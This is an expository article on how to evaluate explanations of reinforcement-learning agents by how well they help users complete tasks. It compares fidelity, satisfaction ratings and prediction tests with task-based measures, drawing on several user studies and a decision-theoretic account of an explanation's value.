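# Evaluating explanations of reinforcement learning agents by how well they help users complete tasks

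## What does it mean to judge an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent by a task?

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is a field of AI research that develops methods for explaining the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. An XRL method may produce a heat map over a game screen, a series of video clips, a bar chart, a decision tree or a paragraph of English. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. The field has no settled way to compare these explanations, and there is no common unit for measuring a heat map against a decision tree.

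Task-grounded evaluation measures explanations on a common scale by giving each one to a user with a task and scoring how well the user does it. The user is usually a person, but in some recent designs it is a language model. Most work on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) relies instead on proxies for usefulness: fidelity (how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the agent's decisions), satisfaction ratings, or tests of whether users can predict the agent's behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on ratings, without testing it against its goal or with its intended audience.

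### Agents, rewards and policies

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to use a six-by-six board called Treasure Grid in the benchmark they describe in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. Some squares hold a large treasure worth +10, a small treasure worth +1, or a pit worth −5. The agent is the program that moves around the board. The state is the situation it faces at a given step, here its position and the layout of the squares. An action is a move, and the reward is the number the environment returns after it. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule.

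The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Suppose an episode ends at the first treasure or pit, and the agent stands one move from a small treasure with reward 1 and six moves from a large one with reward 10. With γ = 0.99, the small treasure is worth 1 and the large one 0.99⁵ × 10, or about 9.5, so a well-trained agent heads for the large one. With γ = 0.3, the large treasure is worth about 0.02, so the agent takes the small one.

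Rachum and colleagues intend to plant faults in their agents, including a discount of 0.3 and reward clipping, a common training technique that on this board gives large and small treasures the same reward. From this starting square, an agent with either fault would walk to the nearest treasure, so somebody watching could not tell which fault it had. Repairing the first fault requires a new discount factor, while repairing the second requires restoring the original rewards. An explanation is useful to the person making the repair if it helps them tell which fault the agent has.

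### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

Much of the explanation research that XRL inherited concerns supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Each decision is separate and has a right answer. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it to learning to ride a bicycle, where nobody tells the child the correct handlebar angle and the only feedback is staying up or falling. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, adds that the reward for an action may arrive long afterwards, and that successive observations depend on one another, whereas supervised learning assumes they are independent.

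Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the consequences with another gridworld. The agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, and some squares are ice, which carries a small chance of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, true answers include that it picked up the blue key some moves ago, that the blue lock lies several moves ahead, and that it prefers speed to safety and will risk the ice. An explanation that only ranks the features of the current state, as explanations of classifiers commonly do, has trouble expressing any of these. Gajcin and Dusparic also point out that some methods for classifiers are hard to apply in practice because they use the training data set, and a reinforcement learning agent has no natural equivalent of one.

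Because there are no labels for the correct action at each step, experimenters cannot score a user's understanding by comparing each answer with a correct move. They can instead test whether the user predicts what the agent does, or measure the outcome of a whole episode once the user has acted.

### The kinds of explanation

Researchers commonly divide explanations by scope. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as one move in a board game, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. Saulières adds an intermediate category for explanations of a particular sequence of moves.

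Saliency maps are local explanations that mark the parts of the input that most affected a decision, usually as a coloured overlay on the game screen. The method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) perturbs small patches of the image one at a time and measures how much the agent's output changes, with larger changes indicating more important patches. Gajcin and Dusparic report that such maps showed that a poorly performing Ms. Pac-Man agent was not attending to the ghosts.

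Behaviour summaries are global. They show a selection of moments from the agent's play, since nobody can review its behaviour in every state. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, relies on the Q-value Q(s, a): the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

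I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

When a healthy agent on Treasure Grid is six moves from a large treasure and right beside a pit, its best action is worth about 9.5 and its worst −5, so the state's importance is about 14.5. On open floor at the same distance, a step in the wrong direction is worth about 0.2 less than the best action. The summary would include the first state but not the second. *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains that the algorithm keeps the most important states it meets in simulation, along with the steps around them, and that a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen, so that the clips do not all show the same scene.

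Reward decomposition, a local method, splits the reward into meaningful parts and learns a separate Q-value for each. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives the example of real-time strategy games, where one part might be damage to enemies and another damage to allies. The separate Q-values add up to the ordinary Q-value. Bars showing these values for two rival actions let a user see which trade-off led the agent to prefer one of them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines these bars with clips from HIGHLIGHTS, a global method.

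Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the state that would have led the agent to act differently. On Treasure Grid, the agent with a discount of 0.3 would turn towards the large treasure if the small one were five moves away instead of one. The agent with clipped rewards would still go for the small one, because it is still nearer, so this counterfactual would distinguish the two faults. However, *RACCER* (2023) stresses that in sequential tasks, two states with similar features can be many moves apart, so a state that looks only slightly different on the screen may be hard for the agent to reach.

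Decision-tree and program extraction replaces the neural network with a simpler model that a person can read. This model learns to imitate the policy and is either a tree of yes-or-no tests, as in a method called VIPER, or a short program. The explanation is global, though a reader can also follow a single path through the tree to account for one action. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the user is reading an approximation, and the original policy may differ from it.

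Natural-language reasons are sentences about why the agent acted, and they can be local or global in scope. Earlier systems filled in templates or learned from human-written explanations of an agent's actions. Milani and colleagues warn that learned explanations can be plausible without being valid, and so create unfounded trust. Newer systems combine a language model with other explanation methods. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), for instance, the language model works from material including feature-importance scores and decomposed Q-values, and a language model also rewrites the reward function's code to separate its components.

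### Three levels of evaluation

The standard scheme for evaluating explanations of any machine learning model comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The scheme's three levels differ in who takes part and what they do.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as the sparsity of a model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

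Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how to change the input to get a desired output. They don't need to be domain experts, so these experiments cost less and can include more people.

Application-grounded evaluation involves real people doing real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients with a model's help. The experts may perform the exact task or a shortened version. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success here as strong evidence because the experiment directly tests the objective the system was built for. Application-grounded evaluation is also the most expensive of the three kinds of evaluation.

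Task-grounded evaluation is defined by the outcome that experimenters score. It can occur at more than one of the three levels, so it is not a fourth. If traffic engineers used explanations to repair the controller of a real junction, the study would be application-grounded. If volunteers recruited online played a cooperative game with an agent, it would be human-grounded, because the volunteers and the game would be substitutes for real users and real work. A prediction test is also human-grounded, but it is not task-grounded as the term is used here, because participants do nothing with their predictions.

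An evaluation that puts a language model in the user's role fits the 2017 scheme badly. No human takes part, yet the evaluation measures the performance of a repaired agent, not a formal property of the explanation. Rachum and colleagues say their design follows the spirit of application-grounded evaluation. That description is generous, because the scheme requires real humans at that level.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a paper's claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. They also imagine a large matrix with real-world tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and task performance in each cell. Patterns in the matrix could indicate which method to try on a new problem. They expect the matrix to take a lot of work to build, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

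### Actionability and the people who act

Gyevnar and Towers define actionability as the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour. The change need not be an improvement, so an explanation that persuades a user to follow bad advice counts as actionable. The harm can be detected only from the user's score on the task.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, use "actionable" more broadly, for research on neural networks in general. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability research, and they count a decision as an action only if people would not otherwise have made it. They grade work by how concretely it specifies the action and how well it validates the result. The most direct measure they propose for end users' actions is whether explanations improve human performance on the task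 the model supports.

What people might do with an explanation varies a good deal. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed 14 end users in education and medicine and catalogued 12 categories of information on which they relied to take 60 different actions. Experiments on reinforcement learning agents involve a narrower set of users:

- A developer repairs an agent that performs badly, by changing its code, its rewards or its training.
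- A teammate coordinates with an agent while both of them act in the same environment.
- An advised person decides whether to take the action that the agent recommends. In one experiment that Gyevnar and Towers cite, people solved chess puzzles with explanatory help from an agent.
- A learner studies an agent in order to become better at the task. Orgad and colleagues point to work that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and passed them on to human grandmasters.
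- A teacher corrects the agent's goal. Designers sometimes specify a reward that the agent can satisfy in an unintended way, as in Gajcin and Dusparic's example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust in order to collect more.

Gyevnar and Towers observe that an explanation designed for debugging will help a researcher but will not help end users judge how far to trust the agent. A method can therefore rank high for one user and low for another even when both experiments are sound.

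### Debugging and teaming

Gyevnar and Towers divide the uses of explanations into debugging and teaming. In debugging, developers check an agent before release and investigate faults afterwards. Teaming covers explanations used while the agent is operating, and takes three forms: oversight, where humans observe or instruct the agent; support, where a human does the task and the agent assists; and cooperation, where both work in the same environment.

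Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the measures for debugging and teaming with a gridworld of farmers, soldiers and skeletons in which the trained agent controls one soldier. For debugging, a participant who has seen explanations might predict the soldier's next move or sub-goal, identify a change to the map that would alter its action, or pick its overall goal from a list that includes protecting the villager and dying as soon as possible. The experimenter can also measure how long participants take to answer. For teaming, the participant controls a villager. The soldier announces that it will cross a bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south, the villager moves closer to the soldier and continues farming, and the experimenter records the final score. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting conflicts, such as two agents blocking each other's way, and measuring how long the work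 takes.

As Rachum and colleagues point out, task completion appears only on the teaming side of this layout. The debugging measures test whether a developer can predict what the agent will do or identify its goal, and a developer could do both correctly and still fail to fix the agent. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that scores the repaired agent instead. The division also has no obvious place for two of the five users, the learner and the teacher. A learner's progress shows once the agent is no longer there to help, and a teacher may face an agent that flawlessly pursues the wrong goal.

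## Why are fidelity scores, user ratings and prediction tests not enough?

An explanation can do well on fidelity, user ratings and prediction tests and still leave the user with no idea what to do next. Gyevnar and Towers say researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity and performance. Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 XRL papers and found user studies in only 16, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*.

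### Fidelity

Experimenters can use perturbation to measure the fidelity of explanations that rank features, such as saliency maps. They alter the highest-ranked features of a state and give the altered state to the agent. If the agent picks a different action, those features mattered to the decision. Altering the low-ranked features should not change the action. Repeating the test over many states gives a score, such as the share of states in which the action changed.

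*XRL-Bench* (2024) is a software platform that compares explanation methods automatically. Users create an environment, an explainer and an evaluator, and need only a few lines of code to go from loading the environment to scoring the explanations. Milani and colleagues had also called for standard benchmarks, but they held that a proper comparison of XRL methods must involve people.

The two faulty agents on Treasure Grid, one with a discount of 0.3 and one with clipped rewards, show how an explanation can be faithful and still not help. Suppose the large treasure lies in the opposite direction from the nearby small one, and each agent's saliency map ranks the small treasure first and the large treasure last. Both agents turn round and head for the large treasure if the experimenter removes the small one, but carry on as before if the experimenter removes the large one instead. The two maps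 are identical, and both pass the perturbation test perfectly. They show a developer that the agent is wrongly ignoring the large treasure, but not whether to change the discount factor or restore the original rewards.

Perturbation also has a technical weakness, because a trained policy generally has no defined output for a state with some features missing, and crude masking can produce states unlike any the agent has encountered. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by averaging over the states that the agent visits and that share the remaining features.

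*ReShap* itself is mainly a method for extracting a readable model, or surrogate, from an agent's neural network. For surrogates, fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action:

F = (number of states where π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of states tested)

In a *ReShap* decision tree that serves as a surrogate for an agent playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man, one branch selects action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The agent took action 7 in about 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that reach the end of this branch, so the rule is very faithful. But the features are outputs of a neural network that compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. When they used a language model to put the rule into English, the resulting text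 attributed the action to feature 13 exceeding its threshold, which doesn't help a developer who wants to know why the agent keeps running into ghosts.

Another Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action at every step. The decision tree for it shrank to a single leaf, and every surrogate matched the agent trivially, so fidelity scores could not distinguish the methods. A developer could tell from the one-leaf tree that something was wrong, but not what had caused it.

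Fidelity also counts every state equally, although a few states may decide how an episode ends. Qian and colleagues compared two surrogates of the same agent in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states, and a logistic regression did so in 73.0%. But when the surrogates played the game, the tree achieved 45.6% of the agent's return and the regression achieved 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. However, a surrogate's return doesn't measure how well users complete tasks either, and a surrogate with twice the agent's return may still be a poor guide to what the agent does.

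Fidelity is sometimes measured on a different explanation from the one users see. Qian and colleagues computed fidelity on full decision trees but printed only three levels of them to make them readable. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains an agent with a graph of causes and effects, and tests fidelity by using such graphs to predict the agent's actions. In MicroRTS-Lite, a small real-time strategy game, the graphs predicted 86.0% of actions correctly, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree and 75.3% for a linear model. In CartPole, a simple balancing problem, the decision tree did better, with 94.1% against 91.4% for the graphs. The graphs in these tests connected the game's state features to the agent's actions, whereas the graphs later shown to people connected counts of units, such as the number of barracks and the number of soldiers.

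### Ratings

Researchers usually collect ratings with Likert items, which are statements or questions answered on a scale, most often from 1 to 5. Many follow the 2018 recommendations of Robert Hoffman and colleagues, which include an Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a Trust Scale. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) used both scales alongside a prediction test, so their experiment shows how far ratings agree with prediction test results.

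In one study, 120 people recruited online watched an agent play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They were divided evenly into four groups. One group had only the video. Another could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and received an answer naming the relevant variables. The other two groups received answers drawn from a causal model of the game, in either a short or a detailed version. One such answer was that the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks to get more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

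Participants rated what they had seen after each of five clips, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned none, so the maximum was 16 and always answering "I don't know" would have earned 8. Participants averaged 10.90 with short causal explanations, 10.20 with detailed ones, 8.97 with relevant variables and 8.53 with no explanation. Those given the short causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006), meaning that a gap at least this large would be very unlikely if the explanations made no difference. They also scored significantly higher than those given relevant variables (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed explanations did not differ significantly from those in any other condition.

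The ratings were only loosely related to these scores. Participants with short causal explanations predicted better than those who only saw the video, but did not rate their understanding significantly higher (p = 0.497). Trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups on any of the four items (confident, predictable, reliable and safe). The video-only group gave slightly higher average ratings than the group with relevant variables on all four satisfaction items. Madumal and colleagues did not report a test of this difference, and it may be due to chance. It is also unclear what people are rating when they have received no explanation.

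Researchers still use ratings of this kind. Zhang and colleagues took their explanation items from the 2020 study and gave them to eight experts in real-time strategy games, each with more than seven years of experience. The experts rated the local causal graphs, which concern a single game state, at an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent, 4.50 for being satisfying and 4.38 for containing enough information. The trust items averaged between 4.00 and 4.75. Zhang and colleagues report these ratings only for their own method, so the scores cannot be compared with those of other methods. A loop in one graph, in which two types of unit each reduced the number of the other, initially confused one expert, who understood it as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained it. Users outside a study would not have that help. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as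 exploratory and say it was too small for quantitative comparison.

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work through a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and then rate their overall trust in it from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would rely on them fully). The participants did not have to rely on the model, so a generous rating had no consequences for them. More trust is also an improvement only if the agent deserves it, which the scale doesn't measure. Qian and colleagues list the use of one game and one kind of surrogate among the study's limitations.

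Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings may depend more than objective measures on who the participants are and how the questions are worded. They still recommend collecting ratings, which can show what users prefer and whether they are likely to adopt a tool, together with objective scores to see whether people's beliefs match their performance. A user with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than one who has seen no explanation.

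### Prediction tests

Prediction tests have right answers, so they are harder to do well on than questionnaires. But Gyevnar and Towers find drawbacks in each of their five debugging measures.

| Measure | What the experimenter records | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Whether the user picks the agent's next action, or its next several actions | Hard to set up when there are many possible actions; can be easy to guess; of little value when episodes are long |
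| Goal prediction | Whether the user picks the agent's overall goal from a list | Needs several reward functions, each with a description and a trained agent |
| Sub-goal prediction | Whether the user picks what the agent will try to do over the next few actions | No agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label states by hand |
| Counterfactual policy | Whether the user finds a change to the state that would alter the agent's action | Computing the smallest such change is expensive |
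| Time taken | How long the user takes to answer | Very noisy |

Several of these tests also restrict which explanations researchers can evaluate, because some explanations contain the answer. An explanation that names the agent's next action makes next-action prediction pointless, and one that states the full goal does the same for goal prediction. Counterfactual explanations commonly include the change of state that users must identify in the counterfactual test. Gyevnar and Towers consider sub-goal prediction less prone to this problem. On Treasure Grid, the developer needs the counterfactual that distinguishes the two faults, but a counterfactual test would have to exclude it.

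The comprehension task in *ReShap* has the same problem. Participants saw a game state and the decision tree, and had to infer which action the tree would choose. They could find the answer by following the branches. A high score would show that people can trace a tree, but not that they can predict the original agent, because the experimenters compared each answer with the tree's output.

In *CausalXRL*, the eight experts chose between possible next developments in the game. They answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the causal graph and 4 of 8 in the control condition. The control condition included a different explanation, SHAP values, which assign each feature a share of the credit for a decision. It also let the experts look back through earlier states, which they could not do with the causal graph. Because the conditions differed in both the explanation and the access to earlier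 states, the result does not isolate the effect of the graph.

A larger experiment from 2019 shows that two reasonable tests of understanding can give conflicting results for the same people. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues assigned 124 people with no background in AI to see saliency maps, reward-decomposition bars, both, or neither. Participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each time, they predicted which of four quadrants it would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation assigned to them. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions with a rubric.

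Participants who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but they did not consistently make better predictions. Prediction accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations had the lowest accuracy of the four groups and those with neither had the highest. Some people with both tried to account for everything on the screen, while people with neither got one of these decisions right by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations still predicted correctly.

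The same experiment also revealed a flaw in the agent that a prediction score would miss, although finding it would matter more to a developer than predicting the agent's actions. The agent expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies, because its learning algorithm estimated the value of a policy that still made random exploratory moves, some of them against friendly units. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia and regard it as a kind of bug. Only eight participants pointed it out, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit when it had an alternative, so someone could predict its actions well without noticing the error, and noticing it would do little to improve their predictions.

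Recruiting people is expensive, so some researchers have tried to estimate the results of prediction tests without them. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure simulatability, which is how easily a person could work out a policy's action by hand. They convert each policy into a plain program that carries out its operations one after another, which they call unfolding. They use the time the program takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. They keep the two measures separate because a reader follows only one path through a decision tree to find an action, so a large tree may still be quick to use.

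Kohler and colleagues applied the method to roughly 40,000 policies, far more than any user study could cover, and reported conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. They found that no type of policy had the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. Without unfolding, policies of the same type received almost the same scores whatever their size, which contradicts the user studies. The measure estimates how hard a policy is to simulate, which is far from measuring how useful it is, and it ignores what the inputs mean. A short tree that tests features 13, 7 and 11 would score well on both speed and size, even if users didn't know what those features meant.

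### Identifying an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of ratings with objective performance. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different reward functions. One agent earned a point for each dot it ate. Another earned points for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make vulnerable. The third earned half a point for every step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point for every step, so its goal was to die quickly. Towers and colleagues included this irrational goal because a person debugging a real agent needs to recognise behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

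The study recruited 100 people online. Each participant saw four types of explanation and answered four questions about each type, choosing the agent's goal from four options. This gave 400 answers per type. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. After each set of questions, participants rated their confidence, how easy the goal was to identify, and how well they understood the explanation.

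| Explanation method | What the participant saw | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent playing from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
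| Optimal Action Description | A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The two methods that concern the agent's future did better than the two that concern only its next action, but the reward summary was still unreliable. Its accuracy was near chance for three goals and 50.5% for the agent whose goal was to die. Participants could identify that agent from the minus signs because it was the only one with negative rewards. Only the videos led to accuracy significantly above chance for every goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts.

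Participants rated the videos highest and were most accurate with them, but the order of the other explanations by rating mostly didn't match their order by accuracy. The reward summary had the second-highest accuracy and the lowest average on all three ratings. Participants rated their understanding of the next-action description almost as highly as their understanding of the videos (3.50 against 3.56), although they were right about half as often with it. For most of the explanations, Towers and colleagues found no correlation across participants between accuracy and the ratings of ease or understanding.

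Participants were also overconfident. They marked 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps as confident or very confident, and got only 23.9% of those right. With the next-action description, only 20.8% of the answers they felt very confident about were correct. The exception was the videos, where accuracy rose steadily with confidence apart from five answers at the lowest confidence level. Response times were little help in identifying correct answers either. Correct answers took longer than wrong ones for the next-action description, but the difference was not significant for the other three methods.

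Towers and colleagues compare their results with two earlier experiments that also used agents with different rewards. In one, which combined behaviour summaries with reward decomposition, participants chose which of two agents they preferred. In the other, participants saw counterfactual images and named the two rewards that mattered most to the agent. In Towers and colleagues' interpretation, participants in all three experiments performed poorly but were highly confident, and their ratings had little or no relation to their accuracy.

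The study lacks an important control condition, in which participants answer the questions without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including one in any study. It would have mattered here because the 25% benchmark assumes that people have no preference among the answers, but participants who saw the next-action description chose survival 144 times out of 400 and losing a life only 86 times. Someone who tends to choose survival will identify the surviving agent more than a quarter of the time even without an explanation.

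The next-action description may be the closest thing to a baseline in the data, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest that such a description could serve as the no-explanation condition. Compared with its 28.7%, the videos scored about 24 percentage points higher, the reward summary about 6 points higher, and the saliency map about 6 points lower. These differences are only a rough guide. The best method was a video of the agent playing, and the study doesn't show whether an ordinary clip of the same agent would have worked as well.

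Towers and colleagues list other limitations. Some participants said that the instructions or explanations confused them, each method was tested with only four questions, and there were no attention checks once the questions began. The agents sometimes played badly for their own goals, which may have made those goals harder to recognise. The accuracy figures may therefore understate what a well-trained user could do, but these limitations don't make the ratings more trustworthy, since confused participants should have reported low confidence.

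### What the proxies are good for

The strongest practical argument for proxies is that they take less time and effort than task studies. A research group can compute fidelity for dozens of methods overnight and discard those that misdescribe the agent before asking anyone to use them. Madumal and colleagues reasoned this way when they checked that their causal model could predict agents' actions before testing it on people. They argued that a model that cannot predict what the agent does will be of no use to the person receiving the explanation. Their model's best accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II but only 56.9% in BipedalWalker, a walking simulation with continuous actions, so they could see where it was not ready without recruiting participants.

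Proxies also help locate the cause of a failure. Suppose developers with an explanation repair no more agents than developers without one. Low fidelity would suggest that the explanation describes the agent inaccurately. If fidelity is high but the developers cannot predict the agent's behavior, they have probably misread the explanation. If they predict it well but still cannot repair the agent, the explanation probably leaves out information they need for the repair. These problems need different fixes, but a task score alone would not distinguish them.

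The Ms. Pac-Man results include such a diagnosis. The most common answer from participants with saliency maps was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. If so, making the map more faithful would not help, because the problem is how people interpret it. The ratings are also informative about the reward summary. Participants found it the hardest to understand, and it requires some knowledge of how rewards work, so a clearer presentation might improve it.

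Fidelity scores are still needed to catch explanations that are persuasive but false, because a task score can reward them. Suppose an agent's advice is right 90% of the time and a user working alone is right 70% of the time. Invented but convincing reasons could persuade the user to accept every recommendation, which would raise the user's score from 70% to 90%. But the user would have learned nothing true about the agent and would also follow its advice when it is wrong. Checking the stated reasons against what drives the agent's decisions could expose the false explanations before the user relies on them.

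## What makes a task a fair test of an explanation?

A badly designed task can mislead researchers as easily as a satisfaction rating can. A fair task meets six conditions. The user has a real choice of action, and the explanation could affect that choice. The task is neither trivial nor impossible without the explanation. Experimenters judge success against a ground truth that is independent of the explanation. The task does not favour one output format, and the test cases are new to the user.

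### A choice that the explanation could change

For example, a user might receive recommendations from an agent that is right 80% of the time. Following a recommendation earns 10 points if the agent is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. Overriding the agent always earns 2 points. A user who knows only these figures should follow every recommendation, which earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average.

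If the penalty for overriding were 30 points instead, following would be the best action even when the user knew that the agent was wrong, so no explanation could raise the best possible score. A null result from such a task would not be evidence about the quality of the explanations.

An explanation can also be informative without changing what the user should do. With the original payoffs, the user should follow the agent whenever it is more than about 73% likely to be right. Suppose an explanation lets the user sort the recommendations into two equal groups, and the agent is right 85% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The user should still follow the agent in both groups, and still earns an average of 4 points per decision. If overriding earned 4 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 80%. The user would then override in the weaker group, and the same explanation would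 raise the user's average score by 0.75 points per decision.

An explanation may also cover a different aspect of the agent from the one the task tests. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) notes that XRL methods may explain a single action, a sequence of actions, the whole policy, the agent's objective or its learning. It describes a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. Each choice of the song is acceptable by itself, so a method that explains single actions has nothing to explain, although the operators would urgently want to know why the song keeps coming up. If a saliency map did badly on a task that involved repairing this fault, the result would show that the map was the wrong tool for the fault, not that it explains single decisions badly.

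### The value of an explanation to an ideal user

Decision theory gives a way to calculate how much an explanation could help. Let x be what the user already sees, e the explanation, a the user's action and u the resulting payoff. The value of the explanation is:

V(e) = E[maxₐ E(u | x, e)] − E[maxₐ E(u | x)]

The inner expectation is the average payoff of an action given what the user knows. An ideal user picks the action with the highest average payoff, and the outer expectation averages that payoff over all situations that may arise. The first term is therefore the best score anyone could expect with the explanation, and the second is the best without it.

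Suppose the explanation in the example includes a warning, which appears in 75% of the cases where the agent is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. The ideal user overrides the agent when the warning appears and follows it otherwise:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Best action | Contribution to average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8% of cases | 15% of cases | Override | 0.23 × 2 = 0.46 |
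| No warning | 72% of cases | 5% of cases | Follow | 0.72 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.20 |

The warning raises the average payoff from 4 to 6.66 points per decision, a gain of 2.66. A user who always knew whether the agent was right would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points, so the most any explanation could add is 4.4. The warning provides about 60% of that.

This value is never negative, because an ideal user can ignore a signal that doesn't help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this point and adds that real people may misinterpret a signal or give it the wrong weight. Someone who mistook the warning for an endorsement and followed only the recommendations that carried it would average −0.66 points, compared with the 4 points available to a user who never saw the warning.

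### When the explanation contains nothing new

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal user who could have computed it from x. If e is a function of x, anyone who knows x also knows e. Every action then has the same expected payoff with the explanation as without it:

E(u | x, e) = E(u | x)

The best action stays the same, and the two terms of V(e) cancel. In their setting, x contains the model's prediction and the features it uses, and the explanation is any function of the two. This covers most explanations of classifiers, including saliency scores and counterfactuals.

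Suppose the warning in the example appears whenever an enemy is within three squares of the agent, and the user can see the board. The ideal user would already know that the agent makes mistakes in these positions and would earn 6.66 with or without the warning. A real user who hadn't noticed the pattern would earn 4 without the warning and could earn 6.66 with it. The warning would help only by saving effort or directing attention.

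Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect user. One extracts only a noisy version of the information in the raw features, and may find the explanation easier to work from. The other has accurate beliefs but does not reliably choose the best action. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests aiming explanations at signals that the AI's predictions reflect but people's decisions do not.

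Experimenters therefore need to decide what the user can see, since this determines what the test measures. In the planned EvalXRL benchmark, the language model that repairs the agent can read the source code and the agent's parameters, and can run experiments. An ideal debugger could compute most explanations from these, so any lift would mainly measure the effort the explanation saved. A limit on time or computation matters because a user with unlimited time might eventually work out everything in the explanation alone.

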